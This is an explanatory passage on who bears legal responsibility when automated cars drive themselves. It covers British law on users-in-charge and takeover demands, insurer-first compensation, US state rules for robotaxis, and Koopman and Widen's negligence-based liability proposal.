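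Under the British Act, a user-in-charge isn't criminally liable for the way the car drives itself. If it runs a red light without prompting the user to take over, the company that obtained authorisation for the system answers to regulators. The user still has non-driving duties, such as making sure the car is insured. If the car issues a transition demand, the protection lasts until the time allowed for taking over expires, after which the user is responsible as a driver, even if they haven't touched the wheel.

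This division fits the evidence on takeovers much better than the Level 2 rule, provided the demand comes early enough. The 10 seconds that UN Regulation No. 157 normally allows would probably be enough for a slow but alert driver, though perhaps not for someone who has fallen asleep. A driver's steering may also take longer than that to settle, so they may not yet be driving competently when the legal deadline passes.

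A separate British law from 2018 covers compensation. If an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the maker. The victim doesn't have to wait for a court to divide the blame between the maker and the user. This settles Denning's question of who should bear the loss without anyone having to find fault with the person in the seat.

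The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market a car in Britain in a way that could confuse people into thinking it can drive itself when it is not authorised to do so. The rule is meant to prevent that misunderstanding, whereas the jury in Miami had to consider after a death whether the name "Autopilot" had misled a driver.

Responsibility is simpler for a robotaxi with no driver. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator under traffic law, whether or not anyone is aboard. A California law that applies from July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Neither law requires anything of the rider. Responsibility is harder to assign when a remote operator is driving, because that employee could be blamed as the nearest human even though the company chose the camera, the connection and the number of cars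 to supervise.

Koopman and Widen's proposal covers the cars in between. An injured person who sues over a defective design may need expensive experts to find the fault in the software. Under their approach, the person could instead show that the car's driving would have been negligent if a human had done it. A court would ask, for example, whether a competent driver would have stopped for a cyclist, and would not need to establish why the software didn't.

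They would also give a person at least 10 seconds after a takeover request before responsibility could pass to them. While the person is supposed to supervise, the maker would have to provide effective driver monitoring. A driver who defeats the monitoring or ignores its warnings could still be blamed, but one who was attentive and had no realistic chance to respond would have a defence. The hard cases would be people like the Volvo drivers, who were attentive and had time to respond but relied on the car to act.
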